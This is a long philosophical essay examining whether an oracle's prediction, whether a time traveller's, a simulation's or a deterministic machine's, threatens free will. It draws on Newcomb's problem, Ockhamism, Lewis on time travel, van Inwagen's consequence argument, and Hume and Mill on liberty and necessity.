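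Price (2011), in *Causation, Chance and the Rational Significance of Supernatural Evidence*, quotes the philosopher Ned Hall, who calls anything in the past that carries news from the future a "crystal ball". If a reliable crystal ball shows a coin landing heads, then according to *Three Proposals Regarding a Theory of Chance*, you should be almost certain of heads, even though the chance is one half. In Price's example, God offers you a bet on a fair coin that pays $100 if you back heads and win, or $50 if you back tails and win. Going by the chances, the bets are worth $50 and $25, so you should back heads. Then Satan, who is reliable about such things, tells you that when you bet, the coin lands tails about 99% of the time. If you believe him, backing heads is worth about $1 and backing tails about $49.50.

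Wolfgang Schwarz objects in *Can evidence be inadmissible?* that the chance of heads need not still be one half after the oracle has spoken. If you have good reason to trust the oracle, you must think the laws of nature make its predictions certain, or at least likely, to come true. Once the oracle has written "heads" on the card, that fact and the laws together make heads certain or likely. The chance has changed, and the oracle has only told you its new value. If there are no such laws, the oracle's past successes were luck, and you shouldn't believe it.

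This seems right to me about what follows once the card exists, so the coin test needs more careful wording. The card exists before the toss, so we must suppose that no earlier fact settles the toss except the prediction and whatever produced it. Determinism is still false, because nothing had settled how the coin would land before the oracle wrote anything. Schwarz also allows that the toss may cause the prediction, as happens when an oracle observes the toss. Nobody could tell from the chance alone whether the card depended on the coin or the coin on the card, which is another reason to keep the coin in your own pocket.

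Hall also prefers to say that a crystal ball changes the chances. Price points out that he and Lewis nevertheless agree about how confident you should be. They disagree over what to call a chance, which matters little to someone who only wants to know where the oracle gets its information.

### What a long record shows

Most people would judge an oracle by its record. Suppose the oracle next door has correctly predicted all 1,000 breakfasts so far. A rule that goes back to the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace estimates the probability that its next prediction will be right. The rule adds one to the number of successes and two to the number of trials, then divides the first total by the second. This gives 1001/1002, or about 99.9%. The rule assumes that, before seeing the oracle's record, you thought every success rate from 0% to 100% was equally likely.

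If the oracle has made 1,000 predictions without a mistake, you can be 95% confident, in the statistician's sense, that its error rate is no higher than about 0.3%, because at that rate it would have only about a 5% chance of such a record. A shorter record gives a much looser bound. The page on LessWrong gives its predictor a record of 67 correct predictions out of 67. By Laplace's rule, the next one has a 98.6% chance of being right, but at the same confidence level the error rate could be as high as 4.4%.

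Both calculations assume that the next case is like the earlier ones. A record of a thousand breakfasts is weak evidence about whether the oracle could predict your answer to a job offer in another country. A forecaster who knows your breakfast habits may have no idea. For a time traveller who watches you choose and then comes back, the job offer is no harder than breakfast. The forecaster's record applies to new cases only if you keep choosing in the same way, whereas the time traveller's depends on her still being able to see what you do. If you don't know which kind of oracle wrote the cards, you don't know how far to trust the record beyond breakfast.

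A predictor can also build an impressive record without much skill. The reader who suspected fraud worked out that a guesser has one chance in 2¹⁰⁰ of being right 100 times in a row, then noticed that this assumes people are as likely to take one box as two. If 90% of people take one box, a predictor who always says "one box" has about one chance in 38,000, which is still tiny but much better. The man across the road would have been right on 340 mornings last year if he had written "tea" every night.

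You can build a perfect record by predicting something you have already watched. A woman who has seen a film ten times can recite every line before the actors speak it, but that is no evidence that she could do the same for a film she had never seen. To avoid this problem, people who build predictors test them on held-out data, meaning cases they kept from the predictor while building it.

Now suppose the woman lives through the same Tuesday again and again, and only she remembers the earlier ones. By the third Tuesday she knows what everyone in the café will order. But she has seen only the earlier Tuesdays, and she is forecasting this one by assuming it will go the same way. She might be wrong about a coin toss if the coin can land differently when the day runs again. She might also be wrong if she told people what she knew, because that would make this Tuesday unlike the others. A time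 traveller who visits tomorrow and comes back has seen tomorrow itself, so she doesn't have to assume that a second run will match the first.

### Has an oracle that ran a copy of you seen you choose?

An oracle that simulates you is in much the same position as the woman who relives Tuesday. Lewis called simulation the potentially predictive process "par excellence". To find out whether you will take the $1,000, someone makes a replica of you, puts it in a replica of your situation and sees what it does. The replica might be an atom-for-atom duplicate, a small working model, or a pattern of bits in a computer or beads on an abacus, as long as it matches you in the ways that matter to the choice.

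In Leslie's version, a Professor Laplace has correctly predicted 20,000 of the narrator's choices between one box and two, although the narrator often chose as randomly as he could. The professor uses a computer model of the narrator and his surroundings that runs faster than real life, so it simulates each choice before the narrator makes it. Leslie doesn't think anyone could build such a model in practice. Scanning a brain in enough detail would probably destroy it with X-rays, and quantum physics limits how precisely anyone can know both the position and the momentum of the brain's particles. Small errors would also grow quickly. Even a spectator's gravity would soon noticeably affect billiard balls on a frictionless table.

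If somebody did build the model, the professor would have watched it choose and then inferred what the narrator would choose. The narrator's choice would not cause the model's. Leslie explains this with an imaginary universe whose two halves mirror each other, so that whenever he throws a stone, his double throws one too. He can guarantee the other throw by making his own, which he calls "quasi-causing" it. But he admits, "I do not throw two stones," since the double's own arm throws the second.

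So the professor has made a forecast, inferring the narrator's choice from what the model did earlier. That inference is only as good as the match between the model and the narrator. Even a perfect match would not be enough if chance plays a part. If you and your exact duplicate each let a radioactive atom decide between tea and coffee, the atoms might decay at different times, and you might end up with different drinks. A predictor who had seen your duplicate's drink would be wrong about yours roughly half the time, as the table shows, but one who had seen your own drink would be right.

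The French philosopher Henri Bergson would have disagreed with this description. In *Time and Free Will* (1889), he imagined that Peter has to make a serious and apparently free decision, and asked whether Paul, a philosopher who may live centuries earlier but knows all the conditions under which Peter will act, could predict it with certainty. Bergson thought Paul could know Peter's feelings and motives in only two ways. He might know them from outside, as a novelist knows a character, but then he would also have to know how much each of them counted in the end, which Bergson thought only the final decision could show. Otherwise he would have to go through everything Peter goes through, in the same order and for the same length of time. Bergson argued that Paul would then be Peter, and would be making the decision rather than foreseeing it.

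Bergson's novelist relies on an observation of the outcome, and his second Paul makes the choice himself, so neither of them forecasts in the sense used here. But the argument seems too strong as an account of everyday predictions. Anyone who has seen how much a friend cares about punctuality can predict that he will be angry when his guest arrives an hour late. Bergson accepted that we can say how a friend will very probably act, but he regarded this as a judgment about the friend's character so far. Even if he was right, it is still a prediction about what the friend will do, and an oracle could be very accurate by making many such judgments.

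Bergson also denied that anyone could speed the process up. Astronomers can predict an eclipse in minutes because their equations would stay the same if everything in the sky moved twice as fast. He thought conscious life was different, since feelings that lasted half as long would be different feelings. If so, Leslie's fast computer model doesn't have the same experiences as the narrator. But to predict the narrator's choices, the model only has to make the same ones, and it did so on 20,000 occasions.

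Aaronson goes further than Bergson by proposing that "you" are anything that suffices to predict your future behaviour, so that a perfect simulation of you is you, just as a perfect simulation of multiplication is multiplication. He argues that a predictor that is *always* right about how many boxes you will take must be able to predict everything else about you, even though the number of boxes is far less information. He calls this prediction task "you-complete". In his example, you stand in front of the boxes and remember a patronising counsellor called Andrew at Camp Kirkville, who once caught you hiding candy bars. You count the letters in "Camp Kirkville", "Andrew" and "candy bar", get 27, and take one box because the number is odd. To foresee that, the predictor would have to know about the camp, the counsellor and your unusual way of making decisions. It would need to know about the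 rest of your life too, because you could have used any other memory in the same way.

Aaronson concludes that you can't know whether you are the person in the room or the copy inside the predictor. Pinching yourself is no help, because the copy pinches itself too. The predictor observes the copy's choice in the ordinary way, before deciding whether to fill the box, but it forecasts the original's choice. Aaronson uses this to explain how someone can take one box and win the million without believing that the future affects the past.

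A reader who signed himself Wolfgang suggested that a predictor might need to simulate only a small part of your brain. He added that if everyone came to accept Aaronson's solution, the predictor would only have to check whether you accepted it too. Aaronson replied that you *could* base your choice on anything. But a predictor only has to be right about what you actually do, and hardly anyone chooses by counting letters. People tend to have strong opinions about Newcomb's problem, and a predictor could learn those much more easily than it could simulate a whole brain. So even a long perfect record with ordinary choosers gives you little reason to suspect that you are a copy. You would have a better reason if the predictor were still right after thousands of people had chosen by the silliest methods they could think of, though even then you might suspect instead that it could see the future.

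In the comments on his later lecture, somebody asked Aaronson what the copy finds when it opens the box. He replied that he had been assuming the copy, like the real person, wants the real person to get the money. On that assumption, it doesn't matter what the copy finds. The million might or might not be there, or the copy might vanish as soon as it has decided. If the copy does vanish, anyone who opens the box learns that he is the real person, but only after he has chosen.

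## Is a choice unfree if the oracle has already seen it?

Suppose the time traveller wrote this morning's card after secretly watching you pour the tea. You would have poured the same drink for the same reasons if she had stayed at home, so it is hard to see how she could have made you less free. But the card was there before you got up, so the five-step argument from the fixed past applies to it as it would to any other card.

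### Watching a man walk

Boethius's *The Consolation of Philosophy* gives the classic argument that being seen doesn't make a choice unfree. You look out and see a man walking and the sun rising at the same moment. You can tell that the man walks because he wants to and that the sun has to rise, and your looking makes no difference to either. Boethius thought God sees the whole of time like this. He defined eternity as having all of an endless life at once. On this view, what you do tomorrow is as present to God as the walking man is to you, so strictly speaking God doesn't foresee it.

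Boethius also answered the short version of the argument against free will. If you know that a man is walking, he must be walking, but this necessity is only conditional and doesn't force him to walk.

The example persuades partly because you see the man while he walks, when it is already too late for him not to be taking that step, whether you look or not. He was free because he could have stayed where he was a moment earlier, and Boethius agrees that, before they happened, the sunrise was bound to happen and the walk was not. The time traveller also watched your choice as it happened, but the trouble comes from her carrying the news back to a time when you hadn't chosen. Boethius's God never does that, since he exists outside time. Aquinas compared him to the centre of a circle, which stands in the same relation to every point on the rim. But a written prediction has a date even if its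 author doesn't, as van Inwagen's stone slab shows. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Linda Zagzebski doubts that timelessness fully solves the problem even for God, since we may have no more power over what he timelessly knows than over what he knew yesterday.

Your choosing tea seems to explain how the time traveller knows you chose it. Boethius denied that God's knowledge depends on later events in this way, because he thought it unworthy of God to get knowledge from what people do. But some three centuries earlier, the Christian theologian Origen had written that God knows an event will happen because it is going to happen, and that it doesn't happen because God knows it will. Many recent defenders of free will against an all-seeing oracle have followed Origen.

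### A light that flashes a second early

In Ted Chiang's short story "What's Expected of Us" (2005), the oracle is a device called the Predictor, which looks like a small remote control with a button and a big green light. The light flashes one second before you press the button, because the press sends a signal back in time. Millions of people buy one and take it as evidence that free will is a myth. Some of them lose all motivation and stop eating, speaking and moving. The narrator is sending a warning from the future, and urges people to pretend that they have free will.

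You may have decided two seconds before you pressed, in which case a sensor on your scalp or forearm could trigger the light without information from the future. To rule this out, you could let a Geiger counter press the button whenever it registers the decay of an atom. If the light still flashed a second early, the device would have passed the same test as an oracle that calls fair coin tosses. That would be an astonishing discovery in physics, because it would show that there is already a fact about what will happen a second from now and that something can detect it. As with the coins, it would not show that earlier facts had determined the press. Nor would it show anything special about people, since the light works the same way for a finger and a Geiger counter.

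A friend who sees the light flash learns that you are about to press the button. Seeing it yourself is unsettling, because people are used to finding out what they will do by deciding. If you cover the light with tape, pressing the button feels as it always did, even though the light still flashes underneath. So the unease comes from reading the prediction. Whether you could defy a prediction you have read is a separate problem.

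The people in the story who stop eating have also drawn the wrong conclusion. If their decisions made no difference, the light would flash whatever they decided, but it flashes only when they go on to press the button. So their decisions make a difference even to what happens in the second before they act. A fatalist, who thinks we can never do anything except what we actually do, will answer that once the light has flashed, nobody can avoid pressing the button. Whether that is right depends on whether the flash is fixed in the way that past events usually are.

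### Hard and soft facts

Ockham thought that only part of the past is fixed. Suppose you went to Paris last year and will never go again. Nothing you do now can change the fact that you went. It is also a fact about last year that you went to Paris for the last time, but that fact is partly about the future, and you could still go back. Philosophers call the first kind of fact hard and the second kind soft. Ockham's followers hold that God's past beliefs about your choices are soft facts, and so are not fixed.

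Philosophers have struggled to say exactly what makes a fact soft. When Marilyn Adams revived Ockham's answer in 1967, she counted a fact about the past as soft if it entails something about the future. But if Jack sat down yesterday, it follows that he won't sit down for the first time tomorrow. By her test, even that fact about yesterday is soft, and no hard facts remain. Later definitions avoided such examples, but they became so elaborate that they no longer reflected the simple idea behind them.

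Fischer raised a different objection in 1983. If God's belief that you will have tea is a soft fact, then the same state of God's mind must count as that belief if you have tea, and as some other belief, or none, if you have coffee. This is a strange thing to say about a mind, and even stranger to say about a card. The card lay next door all night with "tea" written on it in ink, and if anything about yesterday is a hard fact, that is.

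Pendergraft and Coates, in *No (New) Troubles with Ockhamism*, trace this kind of objection to David Widerker and van Inwagen. The objection is that even if God's beliefs are soft facts, being free to act differently might still require some plainly hard fact to have been different. Alvin Plantinga, who defends Ockham's answer, gives an example. Carpenter ants moved into Paul's lawn last Saturday, and mowing this afternoon would destroy the colony. God wants the ants to survive, and let them settle there only because he knew that Paul would not mow. If Paul were to mow, the ants would never have moved in. Plantinga thinks Paul can still mow, but the ants' arrival seems as hard a fact as ink on paper.

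One reply is that the card guarantees only that somebody wrote "tea" on it, not that you will choose tea. The time traveller might have lied, or mistaken coffee in a teapot for tea. *The Absurdity of Rational Choice* (Bourne and Caddick Bourne 2024) discusses a similar case by Nikk Effingham, in which a man's future self appears, dying of radiation sickness, and reports that a nuclear war will kill everyone. Nobody can undo the visit, but it could happen exactly as it did without any war. You could trick the man into believing that there had been a war, poison him with polonium and send him back.

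The card guarantees that you have tea only if it is also correct. Lewis (1976) makes this point about foreknowledge in *The Paradoxes of Time Travel*. He divides foreknowledge into the fact that someone holds a belief, which is entirely about the time when they hold it, and the further fact that the belief is correct, which isn't. Likewise, the fact that the card has certain words on it is entirely about last night, and it is compatible with your having coffee. The fact that the card is correct rules out coffee, but it is partly about this morning.

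This seems to me a good answer for any card that a person or a machine could write. It is less convincing for a God who by nature cannot err, because he already had that nature yesterday. If such a God wrote "tea" last night, his writing it looks like a hard fact about the past, and it also guarantees that you will choose tea.

### Facts that depend on your choice

A more direct reply accepts that the oracle's written prediction is a hard fact about the past but denies that this matters. Trenton Merricks argued in 2009 that the important question is whether God's past belief depends on what you do. *Fischer on Foreknowledge and Explanatory Dependence* (Swenson 2017) turns this idea into the principle that you can do something only if there is a possible world in which you do it and every fact up to that moment that doesn't depend on your choice is the same. On this view, the strict reading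 of "could have done otherwise" is nearly right, but it also holds fixed past facts that do depend on your choice.

The table compares this principle with the principle that all hard facts about the past are fixed.

| Fact | Fixed if all hard facts are fixed? | Fixed if only independent facts are fixed? |
|---|---|---|
| Last year's visit to Paris was your last | No | No, if you are now choosing whether to go again |
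| Luke has been afraid of going outside for years | Yes | Yes |
| Your neighbour wrote "tea" because of your habits | Yes | Yes |
| The time traveller wrote "tea" because she saw you pour it | Yes | No |

On Swenson's principle, Luke still can't go outside, which is the right result, because his phobia doesn't depend on what he chooses this morning. The neighbour's forecast is fixed too, but it is harmless because the neighbour could be wrong. Only the time traveller's card is no longer fixed, because it depends on Luke's choice. Paul can also mow his lawn, because the ants are there as a result of his not mowing it.

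Swenson supports the principle with another example. Imagine you believe you are sitting in a time machine that will take you to 1492 if you press its button, and not otherwise. Whether you appeared in 1492 was settled more than five centuries ago. If the whole past were fixed, you would have to conclude either that you can't press the button or that you can't leave it alone. Swenson thinks nobody in the machine would believe this. He argues that we feel we can't affect the past because we assume it never depends on what we do now.

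Fischer and Neal Tognazzini object that the past is fixed because it is over and done with. If so, a past fact is fixed no matter what it depends on. Patrick Todd supports this with a case in which God foresaw that you would do something wrong tomorrow and punished you for it yesterday. The punishment depends on the deed just as God's belief does. But surely you can no longer avoid having been punished, and Todd concludes that you can't avoid the deed either.

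Todd's case is forceful partly because you have lived through the punishment. If you spent yesterday in a cell and know why, you have in effect read the card. Suppose instead that God took the fine from a savings account you never check. Then you would decide tomorrow in the usual way, and it is much less obvious that you couldn't do the right thing and find the account untouched. Andrew Law makes a related reply to a time-travel case by Taylor Cyr, arguing that Cyr confuses what is open as far as someone knows with what is open for them to do.

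The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example without any such memory. When a bank teller presses the alarm button, the signal travels back in time, so the police are already on their way when the robber reaches the counter. Can the teller still choose not to press it? Someone who thinks all hard facts are fixed will say that she could leave it alone only if a fault had set off the alarm at the police station. A defender of dependence will say that if she had left it alone, the police would never have set out.

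The disagreement is about why the past is fixed. Zagzebski suggests that when people call the past necessary, they mean that nobody can now cause or prevent anything in it. We can't undo spilled milk because causes come before their effects, not because the spill is in the past. If she is right, the argument fails for an oracle that sees the future, because your later choice causes the prediction already on the card. Fischer can still insist that an event is fixed simply because it is past, but he then needs some other reason for thinking so.

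### What a time traveller can do

Lewis approached the question through Tim, a time traveller who wants to kill his grandfather. Grandfather died in bed in 1957, but Tim travels to 1920, buys a rifle, practises, and rents a room on Grandfather's route to work. One day in 1921, Grandfather comes within twenty yards of Tim's window. Tim is a good shot and nothing stands in his way, so it seems that he can kill Grandfather. But Grandfather wasn't killed in 1921, so it also seems that Tim can't.

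Lewis thought it could be true both that Tim can kill Grandfather and that he can't, because "can" means that an act is compatible with certain facts, and the context determines which ones. Lewis could speak Finnish in the sense that he had the right sort of larynx and nervous system, unlike an ape, but in another sense he couldn't, because he had never learned the language. Tim can kill Grandfather given his rifle, training and clear line of fire, but not given the further fact that Grandfather lived until 1957. He will fail for some ordinary reason, such as a sudden noise or a loss of nerve.

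When we ask what people can do, we normally leave out facts about what happens later. Tom, an ordinary sniper down the street from Tim, is waiting for Grandfather's business partner. The partner lived until 1934, but we don't conclude that Tom couldn't have shot him. Lewis accused fatalists of disguising facts about the future as facts about the past. It was already true in 1548 that Lewis would not vote Republican in the autumn of 1976, but he could have done so. By the same reasoning, you can pour coffee given your hands, your kettle and the jar on the shelf. You can't if we add that an infallible oracle wrote "tea", but that implies what you will pour this morning, which is the kind of fact we normally leave out.

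This removes the contradiction, but it may seem too easy, because only one sense of "can" may matter for freedom. Wasserman (2026), in *The Paradoxes of Time Travel*, a paper marking fifty years since Lewis's, points to the sense we use when we deliberate or blame people. You could be to blame for breaking a promise to walk across the room, but not for breaking a promise to walk across the ocean. Kadri Vihvelin argues that in this sense you can do something only if you would, or at least might, succeed if you tried. Tim would fail whatever he tried, because he wouldn't exist without Grandfather. Wasserman agrees that Tim can't kill Grandfather, and suggests that part of being able to do something is that doing it is compatible with your own causal history.

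Pouring coffee passes both tests. If you had tried, you would have succeeded, and the time traveller would have seen coffee and written "coffee". Her card is also not part of your causal history, because you would be standing in the same kitchen whatever she had written on it. Your choice is more like a case in Garrett (2026), *Concluding Notes on "The Paradoxes of Time Travel"*, in which Tim strolls past a garden gate that was open all day on 1 May 1921. Garrett says that Tim can close the gate but won't. He criticises Lewis for treating the mere fact that Grandfather survived as a reason why Tim can't kill him. The real reason is that Tim's own existence depends on Grandfather's survival, and nothing like that is true of the gate or your breakfast.

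### Does seeing the future require backward causation?

*Newcomb's Paradox and the Direction of Causation* (Mackie 1977) calls Nozick's Being "the seer". According to Craig, Mackie was among those who objected that seeing a choice before it is made requires backward causation, in which a later event causes an earlier one. Many people think that is impossible. If they are right, nobody could build an oracle that sees your choice in advance, and the question of whether it makes your choice unfree would not arise.

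Craig denies that God's knowledge involves any such cause, since your choice only makes it true beforehand that you will make it. He calls this relation semantic, because it holds between a true statement and whatever makes it true. Suppose a woman born in 1990 becomes president in 2040. Her election makes it true that a future president was born in 1990, but it has no causal effect on her birth.

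The reply may work for God, if knowing all truths is part of his nature, but it doesn't work for the time traveller or the Predictor. A truth about tomorrow can't by itself put ink on a card. The letters on the card depend on what you pour, so something must carry that information from your kitchen to the envelope. Mackie's objection is therefore right about any oracle that people might build or meet. Wasserman concluded in 2021 that causal dependence is the best model even of how God could know what you will do because you will do it.

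Lewis thought backward causation was strange but possible. If you punch a time traveller before he leaves, you may give him a black eye centuries ago. Causes could also run in a circle. A man's older self visits him and explains how to build a time machine. The man remembers the explanation and later uses it to make that same visit. Each step has a cause, but nobody ever worked out the design. Lewis compared this with the Big Bang and the decay of an atom, which most people already accept have no explanation.

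An oracle could also create a circle. Suppose the time traveller sees you pour tea, then goes back and replaces all your coffee with tea. Her visit is now part of the reason you pour tea. Swenson finds it plausible that such circles are impossible, which would limit what God could do with foreknowledge. Whether or not they are possible, a time traveller who replaced your coffee would be influencing your choice, not just observing it.

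Lewis's own theory of causation gives an odd result here, as Wasserman shows. Roughly, one event causes another if the second would not have happened without the first. To decide what would have happened, Lewis looks for the possible world most like ours. He gives most weight to avoiding large violations of the laws of nature, then to matching our world exactly for as long as possible, and then to avoiding small violations. Suppose a man sends a single electron from 1985 to 1955. Lewis must say that the electron would have appeared even if the man had left the machine off, because an electron appearing from nowhere is a tiny violation and lets the world match ours exactly for thirty more years. A whole person appearing from nowhere would be a large violation, so Lewis can say that a person would not have appeared.

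Wasserman finds it implausible that the signal's size should matter so much. If the signal in Chiang's device were a single electron, Lewis's rules would imply that the light would have flashed even if you hadn't pressed the button, which nobody who had played with the device would believe. The example seems to count against Lewis's rules rather than against the idea that the flash depends on your pressing the button.

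### What a block universe adds

In a block universe, tomorrow is as real as yesterday. Lewis describes it as having four dimensions, one of which is time, and a person as a long streak running from birth to death. People often find this picture more threatening than any oracle because tomorrow's events, such as what they eat for breakfast, already exist in it.

If the future already exists, it is easier to understand how an oracle could see your choice, since there is something to see and somewhere for a time traveller to go. Presentists, who believe that only the present exists, find this harder to explain, and some of them deny that there are yet truths about what people will freely do. Craig is a presentist who accepts such truths. Michael Rea and Swenson have argued that these two positions are incompatible, and Bradley Rettler has replied to them.

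The picture also weakens the claim that the past is fixed in a way the future isn't. If the future is just as real as the past, then being real can't be the reason we can't affect the past. Lewis held that nobody can change the future either, because a moment can't first contain tea and then contain coffee. But you can make the future different from how it would have been without you. Garrett asks why people readily think the facts constrain Tim when he travels to 1921 but not when he travels to the year 3000, although both years are equally real.

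But you can't tell what depends on what just from the fact that the universe is a block, just as you can't tell which way a river flows from the dots marking its towns on a map. The block would contain the same cup of tea whether you poured it because of the state of the world before your birth or nothing earlier settled that you would.

### If the card does rule out coffee

David Hunt, following Augustine, argues that you may pour the tea freely even if Fischer and Todd are right that you can't do anything else once the card exists. If the reasoning from the oracle's knowledge doesn't establish that you cannot do otherwise, it fails. If it does establish this, then you cannot do otherwise but still act entirely on your own, because whatever removed the alternative played no part in what you did. Your act would then be a counterexample to the remaining premise, that a free act requires an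 alternative.

This resembles Frankfurt's cases, in which a hidden device would have intervened if someone had started to decide differently. Some philosophers think the resemblance is too weak, because the time traveller would never intervene. Hunt thinks this difference helps his argument, because the usual objections to Frankfurt's cases concern the sign that triggers the device, and the time traveller doesn't need a sign. But his argument will convince only those who already doubt that freedom requires an alternative. Someone who thinks a free choice is a choice between open options will say the card shows there was only one.

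Craig challenges anyone who thinks foreknowledge makes a choice unfree to say what constrained you if nothing made you pour the tea. "Fate?" he asks. "What in the world is that?" Todd answered in 2022 that if God knew beforehand what you would do, there were probably causes already in place that let him know it, and those causes made you unfree. This may be a good reason to worry about an oracle that works from such causes, but the time traveller knew your choice from seeing you pour the tea.

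## Is a choice unfree if the oracle can work it out from earlier facts?

Suppose the oracle is a machine that, unlike the time traveller, cannot see the future. At midnight it scans your brain and your kitchen, calculates what you will drink in the morning, and prints "tea" on a card. The time traveller's card was easy to reconcile with free will because it depended on what you poured. That defence doesn't work here, because the machine's card depends on the state of the world at midnight, which your breakfast did not cause.

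### What a perfect record would show

Suppose the machine has correctly predicted your drink at 1,000 breakfasts that weren't used to train it. That record makes an error rate above about 0.3% unlikely, so the facts at midnight probably settled your choices, or at least left very little chance of the other drink.

An oracle that works out people's choices from earlier facts shows less than determinism, which covers every event. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arguments for Incompatibilism* describes determinism as "a contingent and empirical claim about the laws of nature", so evidence can count for or against it, but breakfast choices are a small and fairly predictable sample of events. The same oracle might do no better than guessing when a Geiger counter will click, since atoms could decay by chance even in a world where people's habits are predictable.

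The record also doesn't show when the matter was settled. You may have made up your mind before you went to bed, and the machine read that decision. Or you may have become a tea drinker through a choice at nineteen that nothing had settled in advance. *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (Aaronson, 2013) mentions Robert Kane's speculation that people exercise freedom only in a few "self-forming actions", which help to define who they are, and otherwise run on autopilot. An incompatibilist who thinks this need not be troubled by 1,000 correct cards. He should worry about a machine that also predicts the formative choices correctly from the state of the world before the person was born.

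### Determinism without an oracle

Unplugging the oracle would not make you any freer, because whatever had settled your choice would still settle it. The oracle would be evidence that earlier facts fix what you do. If that threatens your freedom, it would do so even if no one had built the oracle.

A law can fix what happens without making it predictable. Nozick's remark in Gardner's column that the laws of nature might not be "recursive", or computable, helps to show this. Imagine a numbered list of every possible computer program, and a lamp that follows one law: in minute *n* it lights up if program *n* would eventually stop, and otherwise stays dark. Alan Turing's 1936 work implies that no step-by-step procedure can correctly tell, for every program, whether it would stop. The law therefore fixes what the lamp does in every minute, but no machine could predict all of it. If your breakfasts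 followed a law like that, no oracle could predict them all by computation, but you would have no more say in them than if the law were easy to apply.

Aaronson, by contrast, thinks determinism threatens free will only if somebody could actually use it to predict things. A determinist faced with an unpredictable event can always say that hidden facts determined it, just as a religious person can say that God owns an encyclopedia listing everything that will ever happen. No discovery could refute either claim. He therefore accepts a weak compatibilism, which allows Alice free will in a universe governed by impersonal laws. He rejects a strong compatibilism, which allows her free will even if somebody builds a machine that predicts all her choices and lets her check the predictions afterwards.

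He is right that determinism is hard to test without prediction, but the encyclopedia is a poor substitute for determinism. It only lists Alice's actions, and that list may depend on those actions, as the time traveller's card does. Incompatibilists worry about being determined by laws and past facts that don't depend on her, whether or not anyone can read them.

### The consequence argument

Peter van Inwagen turned this worry into a five-step argument. He named it the consequence argument because, if determinism is true, our acts are the consequences of the laws of nature and the remote past.

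1. Nobody has any choice about what the world was like when dinosaurs were alive.
2. Nobody has any choice about the laws of nature.
3. If determinism is true, the state of the world at that time and the laws together entail everything that anyone does now.
4. If nobody has a choice about certain facts, and those facts entail another fact, then nobody has a choice about that one either.
5. So if determinism is true, nobody has a choice about anything they do.

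The lecture notes *The Consequence Argument* describe the core idea as "a transfer of powerlessness" from the past and the laws to the act. None of the steps involves an oracle. The argument resembles the earlier one about the card in the envelope, with dinosaurs and laws in place of the prediction, but it is harder to answer by saying that the past depends on your choice. A time traveller writes "tea" because you pour tea, whereas nothing the dinosaurs did depended on what you chose for breakfast.

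Van Inwagen's original version of step 4 was looser, and Thomas McKay and David Johnson gave a counterexample to it. Suppose you leave a coin in your pocket all day. You have no choice about its not landing heads, in the sense that nothing you could have done would have made sure it landed heads. In the same sense, you have no choice about its not landing tails. But you do have a choice about whether both facts hold, because if you had tossed the coin, it would have landed heads or tails.

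*A Strengthening of the Consequence Argument for Incompatibilism* explains that the standard repair is to replace "would" with "might". Having no choice about a fact then means that you could not have done anything such that, if you had done it, the fact *might* have been false. You do have a choice about the coin's not landing heads, since it might have landed heads if you had tossed it, so the counterexample disappears. But the argument now needs stronger premises, because the incompatibilist must say that nobody can do anything such that, if they did it, the past or the laws might have been different. The same paper argues that strengthening one of the two premises is enough.

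David Lewis denied the premise about laws in 1981. Suppose determinism is true and you pour tea. Lewis thought that if you had poured coffee instead, the past would have been almost exactly the same, except that a tiny event in your brain just beforehand would have broken what is actually a law. On his view, you can do something such that a law would have been broken if you had done it. This is a much weaker ability than being able to break a law yourself, as you would by throwing a stone faster than light, because pouring coffee breaks no law by itself. An incompatibilist will reply that you were never able to pour coffee if doing so required that earlier event and you couldn't have brought it about. The two sides seem to disagree more about what "able" means than about what would have happened.

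### The gaoler and the friend

Compatibilists had long accepted that people's conduct can be predicted. In *Of Liberty and Necessity*, Hume describes a prisoner with neither money nor influence who sees that the gaoler will stop his escape as surely as the walls will, and would rather try to break through the stone and iron. When the guards take him to the scaffold, he foresees his death as surely from their loyalty as from the working of the axe. Hume is just as sure that a rich, honest friend will not stab him for his silver inkstand, and that a purse of gold left on the pavement at Charing Cross at noon will be gone within the hour.

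Hume thought "liberty" could only mean a power to act or not to act according to what you will. If you choose to sit still you may, and if you choose to move you may. He said this liberty belongs to everyone "who is not a prisoner and in chains". He thought nobody could mean by it that people's acts have no regular connection with their motives, because they plainly have one.

The gaoler in the story is predictable, but only the prisoner is unfree. The gaoler would open the door if he chose to, though everyone knows he won't choose to. A perfect oracle could predict years ahead that he will keep the door shut, and he would still have liberty in Hume's sense.

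Hume defined necessity partly in terms of prediction. When we act, he says, we feel a certain looseness, as if the will could go either way, but a spectator can usually infer what we will do from our motives and character. Even when the spectator can't, he concludes that he could if he knew every circumstance of our situation and temper. For Hume, necessity is only the regular connection between motives and actions, and the inference it allows. He also thought blame requires necessity. If a crime came from nothing lasting in a man's character, it would not count against him, and he would be as innocent afterwards as on the day he was born. On this view, if an oracle found no pattern at all in your conduct, that would be a reason to doubt you were responsible for it.

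Hume saw that if a man who lights a fuse is answerable for the explosion however long the fuse is, then whoever started the chain of causes that ends in our crimes seems answerable for them too. He put this as a problem about God, and answered part of it by observing that a man who has been robbed doesn't resent the thief any less after reflecting on the order of the universe. This explains why people will go on blaming each other, but it doesn't show that they are right to.

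Mill thought, in *A System of Logic*, that if we knew someone thoroughly, and knew everything acting on him, we could predict his conduct as certainly as any physical event. He wrote that "we do not feel ourselves the less free" just because people who know us well are sure what we will do. We may even resent their doubts. If you found a wallet and your oldest friend said she had no idea whether you would return it, you would probably be hurt.

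Mill thought freedom required more than the absence of chains, which was Hume's condition. For Mill, a person is morally free if his habits and temptations do not control him, so that even when he gives in to one he knows he could resist it if he wanted to. He must also be able to change his character if he wishes. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (1998) takes the underlying idea to be that you act freely if you could have resisted your motive had there been good reason to, which is close to Fischer and Ravizza's account. On this view Luke, whose fear keeps him indoors, is unfree, and would be even if nobody could predict what he would do.

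Followers of the social reformer Robert Owen object that our wish to change our character comes from circumstances, not from us. Mill agrees ("Most true"), but says that having no power to change is very different from having a power you won't use unless you want to. That is a good answer to a fatalist, who thinks effort is useless, but a weak one to van Inwagen, who objects that if determinism is true, what we want was settled before there were any people.

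Nozick, in Gardner's column, suggested a way to make the wanting less troubling. We don't mind when facts cause our beliefs. You know that there is a magazine in front of you only if its being there is part of why you believe it. If psychologists were stimulating your brain to make you see a magazine, you wouldn't know it was there, even if one of them had left a copy on the table. So perhaps you shouldn't mind if the fact that an act is better causes you to do it. He admitted that this is reassuring only when people act well. It is hard to see how it helps with someone who keeps the wallet, and questions of responsibility matter most in such cases.

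### Kant's eclipse

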